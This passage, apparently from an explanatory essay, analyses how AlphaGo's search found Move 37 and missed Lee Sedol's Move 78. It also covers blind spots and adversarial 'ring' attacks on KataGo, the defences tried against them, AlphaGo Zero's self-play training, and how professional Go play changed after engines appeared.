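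AlphaGo's choice of Move 37 is some evidence against the reading that gives the move a prior of 0.0000011, because a prior that low would probably have kept it out of the search altogether. A single machine running 40,000 simulations a second would need more than two hours to run 350 million, and AlphaGo had only two hours for the whole game. The larger 2015 version, with 1,202 processors, would need about five minutes if each processor ran 1,000 roll-outs a second. AlphaGo made 106 moves in the game, so it had an average of a little over a minute per move.

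Silver's figure might also have been the prior after the adjustment, in which case the 40,000 holds under either reading. Neither his statement nor Hassabis's settles this.

### What it takes for the move to be played

AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so a single visit to Move 37 is not enough for AlphaGo to choose it. By the time the search first reaches Move 37, the moves that humans prefer have thousands of visits each. Move 37 can catch up only if its average result is better than theirs.

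How much better depends on how long the search runs. Suppose that every other move is worth 0.1, that the human favourite has a prior of 0.4, and that each evaluation returns a move's true value. Move 37 then overtakes the favourite at these points:

| Value of Move 37 | Chance of winning | Most visited move after about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 80,000 simulations |
| 0.12 | 56% | 120,000 simulations |
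| 0.11 | 55.5% | 490,000 simulations |
| 0.10 | 55% | Never |

If Move 37 is worth the same as the other moves, the search divides its visits according to the priors, and the move gets about one simulation in ten thousand however long the search runs. If it is worth five percentage points more, the search gives it nearly all further simulations after trying it once. Half a percentage point more is also enough, but only after about half a million simulations, because the bonuses of the popular moves have to shrink first.

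A rare move needs a higher value than the alternatives, but the margin it needs shrinks as the search gets longer. The search rule doesn't require a brilliant move, so AlphaGo could have chosen Move 37 after rating it slightly above several ordinary moves.

Real evaluations are noisier than this example assumes, which matters most for moves with few visits. In the published version, roll-outs supplied half of a move's average, and each ended in a win (+1) or a loss (−1). If the value network rated Move 37 at 0.2 and the first roll-out lost, the move's average after one visit would be half of 0.2 plus half of −1, or −0.4. Its bonus would also halve. With a prior of 0.0001, the second visit would not come until about 4 million simulations. If the first roll-out won, the average would be 0.6 and the search would visit the move again at once.

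A move whose true chance of winning is 60% would lose its first roll-out about four times in ten if the roll-outs were unbiased. The result of one fast, nearly random game could therefore decide whether the search on a single machine took up a move this rare after one second or after 100 seconds. The larger version would recover within seconds, at 1,000 roll-outs per processor, so the extra hardware also let the search return sooner to a rare move that had lost its first roll-out. Under the exponent reading, the second visit would come after only about 9,000 simulations, and the first roll-out would hardly matter.

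### Could the search have missed it?

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, separates two versions of the title question. One is whether a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, would have played the same move. She answers no, because training involved many random choices, including which positions the network learned from and which earlier versions it played against. In another run, self-play might never have explored moves of this kind, and the program would then not have learned their value.

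Bailey's other question is whether the same trained program would play the move again in the same position. She thinks the search might never have looked at it, and notes that nothing in the paper suggests the value network evaluates every legal move at least once. She concludes that AlphaGo could easily have chosen a different move.

She is right that the program had no rule requiring it to try every move. But she describes the search as drawing moves at random from the network's probabilities, which is true only of the roll-outs. Inside the tree, a simulation always takes the legal move with the highest score. An untried move's bonus keeps growing with the total number of simulations, while an average result can never exceed 1. With an unadjusted prior of 0.0001, even a move competing with a certain win would get a visit after about 4 million simulations.

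In the published design, a long enough search would always have reached Move 37. Whether AlphaGo's search was long enough depends on the assumptions in the tables. In a match game, it would have been very unlikely to miss the move with the exponent or with no adjustment, but it probably would have missed it with the division.

Luck could still have affected the search, in ways that Bailey doesn't mention or mentions only briefly. The roll-outs were random, as she says, and the first few could greatly delay a rare move. AlphaGo also evaluated each position in only one of its eight rotations and reflections, picked at random. A network trained on all eight gives similar but not identical probabilities for each, and even a small difference is proportionally large when the probability is 0.0001. If a different orientation had given Move 37 half the prior probability, its first visit would have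 taken four times as long.

A simple pattern-based predictor also supplied temporary priors for new positions in the tree until the policy network's output arrived. The search could have first visited a move during that short wait if the predictor rated it more highly than the policy network did.

Bailey also argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, because the fast roll-out policy had learned only from human games. That doesn't follow, because a roll-out that tests Move 37 starts with the stone already on the board. The roll-out policy doesn't have to choose the move, only play the rest of the game well enough for the stone to be useful. A human-like player who would never consider the move might still win more often after it is played. The value network may well have contributed more, but under the published design the roll-outs could have favoured the move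 too.

Her first question, about a retrained program, is easier to answer now because other researchers have trained strong Go programs of their own.

### What later engines make of it

In 2016, nobody outside DeepMind had a program strong enough to judge AlphaGo's unusual moves. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, his log of the match, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early move in game 5 looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new idea. Professional commentators had the same difficulty judging move 37 in game 2. Anyone can now use programs stronger than the version of AlphaGo that played Lee. One of the strongest is KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself.

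In December 2019, the game-analysis site AI Sensei ran game 2 through KataGo. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one other move and received a reply, then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo was built by other people and uses different networks, yet it chose the same point out of more than 300, so the move was not an accident of AlphaGo's training.

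KataGo's main developer wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the policy network of a recent version gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. That is about 2,500 times the probability in AlphaGo's network. At a prior of 0.25, the selection rule would try the move within the first few simulations, so a search guided by KataGo's network would not have to explore low-probability moves to find it.

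The two networks rate Move 37 differently because they learned to predict different things. AlphaGo's network estimated what humans would play, and it gave the move a very low probability because humans in 2016 would hardly ever have played it. KataGo's network learned from the choices of a strong program playing itself, for which this kind of shoulder hit is an ordinary option, so it ranked Move 37 among the most probable moves.

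The developer also says the move did not come from deep calculation. There were no sharp tactics to work out, and a strong player could easily see the resulting shapes. The hard part was judging whether those shapes would be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, given the rest of the board. Professionals at the time did not sense that such an exchange could be good in such a position. The developer thinks top professionals sometimes find moves that would surprise strong amateurs in the same way, so Move 37 differs from those moves only in degree.

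This fits the calculation above. AlphaGo needed search to get past the human prior, because its policy network alone would not have proposed the move. But reaching the move required only a large number of simulations, which could have taken about a second. The evaluator then had to rate the resulting position as good, and the developer's comments suggest that this was the difficult step. However, the developer was describing KataGo and had no access to AlphaGo's search, so this is an inference about the 2016 program.

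### Did it decide the game?

On its page, DeepMind calls the move pivotal and says it helped AlphaGo win. In the Barbican Centre's exhibition, Hassabis called it the critical move and spoke of its "decisive role in game two". He added that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is only truly creative if it is also effective.

The engine analysis supports a weaker claim. According to KataGo's developer, modern programs hardly change their evaluation over Move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Another answer in the same discussion says that stronger engines rate the move as very good but not the best, and that KataGo ranks Lee's reply as the best available. An Younggil called that reply exquisite at the time.

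An engine evaluates a position on the assumption that both sides will play well, so a good move keeps the estimate where it was, and only mistakes change it much. By this standard, no single move can win a game against an opponent who replies correctly. The engine results show that neither Move 37 nor Lee's reply was a mistake. AlphaGo's winning advantage must have come from something else, most likely Lee's later mistakes.

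Reports from the day don't single out this move as the turning point either. Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. An Younggil thought the lead had changed hands several times before the endgame, and he gave the highest praise to moves 151, 157 and 159.

The move may have helped AlphaGo by unsettling Lee. It took up a good part of his thinking time, and one LessWrong answer suggests that the surprise itself had a psychological effect, but adds that a random move could do the same. A single game isn't enough to measure this effect. Lee also lost games 1, 3 and 5, so AlphaGo evidently didn't need Move 37 to beat him.

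How Move 37 compared with the moves humans would have chosen matters more for understanding what lies in the tail of a human prior. In the invented five-move position, the rare move E had a chance of winning eight percentage points higher than the human favourite. If the developer is right that other moves were about as good, the gain from Move 37 was close to zero. AlphaGo's search could still have chosen it, since a lead of half a percentage point in the program's own estimate would have been enough. Move 37 shows that a search can choose moves humans rarely play without losing strength, but it is weak evidence that human players had been missing something much better.

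## Rare moves that search missed

AlphaGo's search found Move 37 even though its policy network rated the move very unlikely. Three days later, AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol after he played a move the network had rated equally unlikely. Later Go and chess programs have also missed strong moves, and researchers have shown where the search went wrong in some of those cases.

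### Lee Sedol's Move 78

Lee had lost the first three games when he played White in the fourth on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo had the better position in the middle of the game until Lee placed a stone between two black ones near the centre, a move called a wedge. Demis Hassabis gave it the same one-in-ten-thousand chance as Move 37.

Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, that its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that the estimate fell sharply only at around move 87. Lee had played a strong follow-up at move 82. AlphaGo made a run of poor moves from move 87 and resigned after move 180. Monte Carlo programs often play like this when they are behind, because once every sound move seems to lose, the search can choose a move that wins only if the opponent overlooks an obvious answer.

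AlphaGo missed Lee's move partly because it used the same policy network, which imitated human players, to propose its own moves and to predict his replies. While choosing the moves that led up to a reply, AlphaGo searched that reply very little if the network gave it a probability of 0.0001.

Under the settings published for the 2015 version, without the softmax adjustment, such a reply gets about one simulation in ten thousand unless it looks better than the others. A single machine runs about 2.4 million simulations in a minute. If half of them passed through the position before Move 78, the wedge would have gotten about 120. The resulting position was added to the search tree only after 40 visits, which would have left about 80 simulations to explore the fight that followed, where some of White's later moves might also have looked unlikely.

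This explains why AlphaGo didn't anticipate the wedge, but not its reply at move 79. By then White had played the wedge, so AlphaGo could use its whole search on the resulting position. Its evaluation still favoured Black for several more moves. Either the value network and the roll-outs misjudged the positions that followed, or the search gave too few simulations to White's best continuations. The published estimates don't show which is right. DeepMind could have tested both explanations by rerunning the search with higher priors for Lee's actual moves.

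If the mistake was at move 79, Black must have had a better reply. Go players who have since examined the position with stronger engines generally agree that the wedge at move 78 fails against the best defence. So the move won because AlphaGo didn't find that defence.

### When the prior is wrong and when the evaluator is wrong

The strongest programs since AlphaGo have learned by self-play, so their priors no longer describe human choices, but they still give some moves very low probability. Go programmers call a position a blind spot if the program keeps overlooking the right move there. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, describe blind spots as positions where the best move's prior is almost 0. They note that people find such positions in collections of famous Go problems, whose solutions are hard for most humans too.

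More simulations can make up for a low prior, but they may not help if the evaluator misjudges the position after the right move. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) shows the difference with three chess positions in which the policy network of Leela Chess Zero preferred a wrong move. The percentages under "estimate" are the network's estimated chances of winning after each move, before any search.

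| Position | Prior of the winning move | Prior of the network's favourite | Estimate after the winning move | Estimate after the favourite | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in two moves | 16.0% | 60.7% | 79.4% | 36.2% | 15 |
| Pawn endgame | 20.7% | 50.4% | 90.3% | 18.4% | A few |
| Checkmate in five moves | 16.5% | 35.9% | 63.5% | 64.5% | Not found after more than a million |

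The winning moves in the two checkmate positions had almost the same prior. In the position with the shorter mate, the evaluator gave the winning move a much higher value than the favourite, and the search switched to it after 11 simulations. In the position with the longer mate, the evaluator gave both moves the same value, so its ratings did not steer the search towards the line that led to mate.

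Zhou and Riis call the position a blind spot and blame the policy network for failing to guide the search. But the first move has a prior of 16.5%, so the search visits it almost at once, and this is not a blind spot in the sense of a best move with a prior near zero. The problem must come later in the line. Suppose that each of White's four remaining moves had a prior of 10% and that Black's replies were forced. If the search divided its visits according to the priors, the mate would get about 0.165 × 0.1⁴ of the simulations, or about 16 in a million. The paper gives priors only for the first move, so this explanation is a guess. A conventional chess engine, which checks forcing lines systematically instead of following a policy network, would normally find this mate almost instantly.

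The paper is mainly about Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from heaps and the player who takes the last counter wins. Simple binary arithmetic on the heap sizes gives the winning move in any position. Yet the AlphaZero-style program that Zhou and Riis trained couldn't master boards of ten or more heaps. On larger boards, its policy network chose moves no better than random guessing, and its value network was no better at predicting the winner. Search could then help only near the end of the game, when the program could check all the remaining moves.

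*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines errors of Leela's policy network alone by reading out the move it would choose at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 chess puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of these puzzles (87.3%) required a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The later layers favoured safe play. When the researchers weakened that preference by altering the network's internal activity, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

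In 97.0% of the puzzles, the same network's value output gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the policy chose. The search that Leela uses to generate its training games put an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the correct move. Search corrected the policy's mistakes in these puzzles because the value output was right. It still needed more simulations than it would have with a prior read from the second-last layer, so a search with few simulations would miss some of these moves.

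Puzzles favour search because the winning line is usually short and its result is clear by the end. But there is similar evidence from chess endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a comparison of Leela with perfect play, in which both more training and deeper search greatly increased the number of optimal moves Leela played.

### Blind spots in KataGo

KataGo's search explores less than AlphaGo's. The constant that multiplies the exploration bonus was 1.1 in KataGo's first published version, compared with 5 in AlphaGo, so a move with the same prior and the same number of visits gets less than a quarter of the bonus. Exploring less helps when the prior is accurate, but it makes the search take much longer to correct an inaccurate one.

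On the forum Life in 19x19, the user sunshower reported a position involving a ladder in which the highest-rated KataGo network of its size suggested a game-losing move even after more than 500,000 simulations. An earlier KataGo network handled the position correctly, which led the user to ask whether further training might introduce new blind spots. This is a single user's report, but it shows that a higher-rated network doesn't necessarily play better in every position.

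The evaluator can also misjudge positions. The notes to KataGo's 7×7 opening book mention a variation in which the program has "value blindness" during ordinary analysis. The algorithm that builds the book searches far more than a program does in a game, and it found and corrected this error and several others.

Every earlier program failed almost completely on Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection of Go problems. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes this to shapes so unusual that the programs missed many of the key moves, and to fighting so precise that general knowledge of Go doesn't help much. The KataGo project responded by training a version of its program with about 70% of its self-play games starting from positions in the problem.

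KataGo's policy network learns to predict where the search put its simulations, and its value network learns to predict who won. If self-play never reaches a certain kind of position, neither network gets examples of it. Starting games from such positions supplies those examples. Starting some games after the overlooked move also lets the value network learn what the move is worth, even if the search would not have found it.

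One round of such training is often not enough. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, by Friday9i, a member of the same forum, describes 11 months of further work on this single problem. An expert on the problem looked for mistakes in each new version and supplied positions around them. KataGo then played against itself from those positions until it handled them, and the expert looked for new mistakes. Friday9i said the resulting version had "probably" solved the problem.

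A small change to a position can push a good move into the tail of the prior. Lan and colleagues took positions from real games and added one or two stones that did not affect who was winning, mostly inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a stronger program, running 800 simulations, to check that each added stone was worth no more than a pass. They then looked for added stones that made KataGo switch to a losing move.

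Adding two irrelevant stones to the board made KataGo, searching with 50 simulations per move, play a losing move in 58% of the games tested from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. Without search, the same method made the networks of the tested Go programs err more than 90% of the time. Amateur players checked a sample of the examples and judged the move obviously inferior in 90% of them. In one example, KataGo could have captured a large white group, but with the two stones added, its prior for the capturing move was too small for the search to find the move's value within 50 simulations.

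Fifty simulations is a small search, although Lan and colleagues point out that some Go programs are already stronger than humans with that many. Researchers who attacked KataGo in another way, using only legal play from the beginning of the game, also objected that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes the recent moves, so the added stones make it look as if the program had just wasted a turn.

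### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They call such a program an adversary and its target the victim. The adversary started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves.

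In ordinary self-play, the search chooses both players' moves with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead chose KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's policy network, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo in particular. KataGo searched as if its opponent would play like KataGo, the same kind of assumption that had left AlphaGo unprepared for Move 78.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by inducing it to pass too early. The game then ended, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, stones that were as good as dead still counted. Lan and colleagues objected that players normally remove dead stones before counting, and that by this standard the adversary had lost.

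Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training against it, and the new adversary learned something quite different. It leads KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, and then surrounds and captures the whole group. These are its results against the unmodified program:

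| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the opponent's true win rate at ten million simulations could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, KataGo lost most of its games at that setting, with more than 2,000 times as much search as in the second row.

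Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo through a particular weakness that is simple enough for a person to exploit. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

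KataGo's estimates during these games show that the error came from its value network. For most of a game, the network typically gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. When every branch has such a high value, nothing directs the search toward the dangerous lines. More simulations helped a little, because some reached far enough ahead to include the capture.

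KataGo lost 1,000 games when it played without search, so the policy network failed too. The policy and value outputs come from the same network, so a shape that it represents badly can make both wrong. In the Leela puzzles, the value output was right when the policy was wrong, and a moderate search was enough to correct the policy. Against the ring attack, the value output was also unreliable, so search could not depend on it to correct the policy.

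### Defences against the attack

The KataGo project tried the same remedy it had used for its blind spots. From December 2022, it started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The retrained adversary still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

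Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which had expanded. Another alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.

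The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail for very large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations, and it won two of three games against professionals.

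They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
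| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The results at different simulation counts come from different adversaries, so the rows do not show how one attack weakens as search grows. For example, the adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of its games when its victim used 4,096 simulations.

All but one of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. The 91% in the first row comes from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It plans to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

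The vision transformer program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only meets an opponent like itself may never see the positions that expose its mistake. They acknowledge that the cause could instead be a more general weakness of neural networks, and their experiments don't distinguish the two.

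The fixes also have to be made again for each new program. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the records of these games, includes one in which the professional Ryan Li opened with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern that earlier Go programs were known to misplay. KataGo overcame this weakness by training on hand-made positions. The vision transformer program had not trained on them, and it seems to have developed the same weakness.

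Defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. After the last round, KataGo won most of its games against every earlier adversary when it used at least 16 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but nobody has shown this.

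The games against the May 2024 network appear to be the latest published test of the ring attack on KataGo itself. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions was continuing through 2025. The networks of 2026 might be much harder for a newly trained adversary to beat, but no published win rate shows this.

### What has to hold for search to find a rare move

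Whether search reaches a move humans rarely play depends on the number of simulations, the move's prior and the evaluator. More simulations can make up for a prior that is too low, but search may need far more of them. If the strong move E in the invented position had a prior of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, search would first visit it after about 64 million simulations instead of about 1,000.

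Extra simulations make up for a bad evaluator only if the search reaches positions that the evaluator judges correctly, such as the one just before the ring is captured.

The prior and the evaluator also tend to be wrong about the same moves. When a self-play program gives a move a tiny prior, the move was usually rare in its training games, so the value network has had little training on the positions that follow. The 2015 version of AlphaGo weakened this link by training its value network only on positions that came after a random move. KataGo's developers weaken it by choosing starting positions for self-play, but someone has to find the weakness first.

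## AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games

In October 2017, nineteen months after the match in Seoul, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. Comparing it with the earlier versions helps show the benefits and drawbacks of AlphaGo's human prior.

### Learning from the search's visit counts

In the published design of AlphaGo, the policy network that guided the search was trained on human games and did not learn from the search's results. When the search found a good move that humans rarely play, the network still gave that move a tiny probability the next time a similar position came up, and the search had to overcome it again. AlphaGo Zero trains its network on the search's results.

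A single network supplies both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. It starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. Silver and colleagues then repeat these steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and the network supplies the priors and the evaluations.
2. For every position, the program records what share of the simulations went through each move and which side won the game.
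3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the recorded shares and its estimates come closer to the results.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

AlphaGo Zero uses almost the same selection rule as AlphaGo but no roll-outs. It may also try any legal move, even one that fills in the player's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe from capture). Earlier programs ruled those moves out.

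Step 3 uses this penalty, plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. Setting π(a) to 1 for a human's move and 0 for every other move turns the second part into the penalty that trains a network to imitate humans. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network alone and improves as the network does.

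The invented five-move position shows how quickly this can change a prior. Suppose the network starts with the human probabilities, each search runs 1,600 simulations with c = 5 and accurate evaluations, and the network then reproduces the visit shares exactly.

| Move | Human prior | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
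| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Training raises the probability of moves that the search finds and lowers the probability of those it misses. Move E, the strong move that humans play once in a thousand times, becomes the network's most probable move after two rounds, but the search first visits it after roughly 1,000 simulations. If the search had stopped at 900, E would have had no visits, and training would have pushed its probability towards zero.

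Silver and colleagues added randomness to the self-play games to counter this. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random in proportion to its visits instead of always taking the most visited one. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the priors for the current position. The noise falls mostly on a few moves, which differ each time. By the published formula, about seven of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) get a prior of at least 1% from the noise alone. In an even position, with c = 5, a 1% prior is enough for a move to get its first visit within about 100 simulations, and the search can still drop the move if its evaluation is poor.

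### The same network, trained on human games

Silver and colleagues compared self-play with learning from human games by training a second network with the same architecture on the KGS games and building a similar player around it. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours of training.

They also tested how well the networks predicted moves and results in professional games from a separate collection, GoKifu.

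| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on KGS games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, twice as many blocks of layers | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network also predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS test games, more than any earlier program. The better predictor of human moves was therefore the weaker player, as with some of the networks that AlphaGo's developers compared in 2015. Even so, the self-taught network's first choice matched the professional's move about half the time. The larger network, which played better, agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one. Even without training on human games, the program evidently stayed close to human play in most positions.

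The last column shows mean squared errors, where lower is better, and the self-taught networks have lower errors than the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues write the opposite, that the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of professional games, and they don't explain the discrepancy. If the table is right, self-play produced a better evaluator even for games between humans. Part of the reason might be that, when the human-trained network was trained, errors in predicting a game's result counted for only a hundredth of their normal weight, to stop it from memorising games.

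The two networks have the same architecture, but their training data differs in several ways. The self-taught network trained on 4.9 million games over three days, about 30 times as many as the KGS collection contains. A human game also gives only one move for each position, whereas the visit counts give a share to every move the search tried. In this experiment, the network learned less from these amateur games than from its own improving search. The experiment did not test how much a larger collection of stronger human games would have closed the gap.

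### Results against the earlier versions

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero passed the rating of the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours, it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, while its opponent used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days, on 29 million self-play games. Silver and colleagues rated it in a tournament with five seconds a move:

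| Program | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

After 40 days of training to reproduce the search's choices, AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search was still rated 2,130 Elo points lower than the full program and slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. The same gap in the 2015 program was 1,373 points.

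Removing the human games does not fully explain the 100–0 result, because DeepMind also changed the architecture. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes much deeper networks trainable. It also combined the policy and value networks into one. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of both changes by training four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

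Together, those changes are worth about 1,200 points, and the gap between the 40-day program and the version that beat Lee is 1,446. The four test networks learned from AlphaGo Zero's games and used its search, so the same changes might have helped the older program by a different amount. But a gain of 1,200 points is large enough to account for most of the gap without any change in the source of the training games.

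Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, comes closer to isolating the effect of human data. Master had the same kind of network and learned by the same self-play loop, but its training began with human games, and it kept the hand-made inputs and roll-outs of the version that beat Lee. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 with two hours for each player. Silver and colleagues don't give the size of Master's network or the length of its training, so differences in either could explain some of the gap.

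Master is rated more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, so starting from human games clearly didn't keep it near human level. In the invented position, the prior also began with human probabilities but had moved away from them after three rounds. Starting from human games seems to limit a program much less than keeping a human prior fixed throughout, as the published AlphaGo did.

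### Corner sequences, old and new

Human Go knowledge is most detailed in the corners, where players have worked out standard sequences of moves, called joseki, that give both sides an acceptable result. Silver and colleagues searched the self-play games for five joseki common in professional play, and all five appeared during the three days of training.

AlphaGo Zero's preferred corner sequences changed during training. After 10 hours, it most often played a weak one. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a move inside the opponent's corner on the third line from each edge, which professionals also play. It later came to prefer a previously unknown variation. Ladders are among the first tactics human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, well after the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive.

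AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki it had never seen, which suggests that much of what humans had worked out about corners was sound. The paper reports how often the program played its new variations, but not how many points they gain over the human versions. The gain may be small, as it seems to have been for Move 37.

### How professionals changed after 2016

Professionals soon began to study with strong engines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect in more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players learn from engines mainly in that part.

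"Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty" scored each human move with KataGo. If KataGo's preferred move had a 55% chance of winning and the human's move had 52%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100. Average scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

One way to measure a game's novelty is to find the first move that produces a sequence never recorded before. The earlier this move comes, the more novel the game. It tends to come later as the record of past games grows, because players have already tried more sequences. After 2016, it suddenly came earlier.

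Shin and colleagues then compared the quality of these first new moves with that of all the other moves, before and after strong engines arrived, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. The figures below are percentage points of winning chance, relative to the other moves before 2016.

| | Before strong engines | After strong engines |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
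| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, a move that left the known sequences typically lost about 0.6 points of winning chance compared with other moves. Afterwards, it lost only about 0.1. New moves improved almost twice as much as other moves, but on average they were still slightly worse, even when played by professionals who could study with engines.

The improvement in human play came from more than memorising engine moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues excluded those moves, the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Adding 600,000 moves from engine games to the pre-2016 record hardly changed the rise in novelty, so players were not just repeating engine sequences.

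The study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, and it leaves open whether novelty caused the improvement. It also evaluates moves with KataGo, which many players learn from, so some of the rise might reflect players choosing moves KataGo favors rather than playing better. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because KataGo is so much stronger than humans in ordinary positions. The novelty measure is a larger limitation for the question of rare moves. It counts sequences, so ordinary moves played in an unusual order also count as new, and the study doesn't show how often professionals began to play moves that a policy network trained on human games would have rated very unlikely.

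According to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), engine patterns have replaced the old joseki, which few people now play, and professionals spend hours every day studying with engines. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says players expected to copy the engines' new patterns, but the more important lesson was that a player can abandon any pattern halfway if the rest of the board makes that the better choice. He thinks professionals now memorise fewer long sequences and more general principles.

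### Shin Jinseo against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He started each game with two black stones on the board, worth about 18 points. The match gave an indication of how much the top players had learned and whether an engine could still surprise them.

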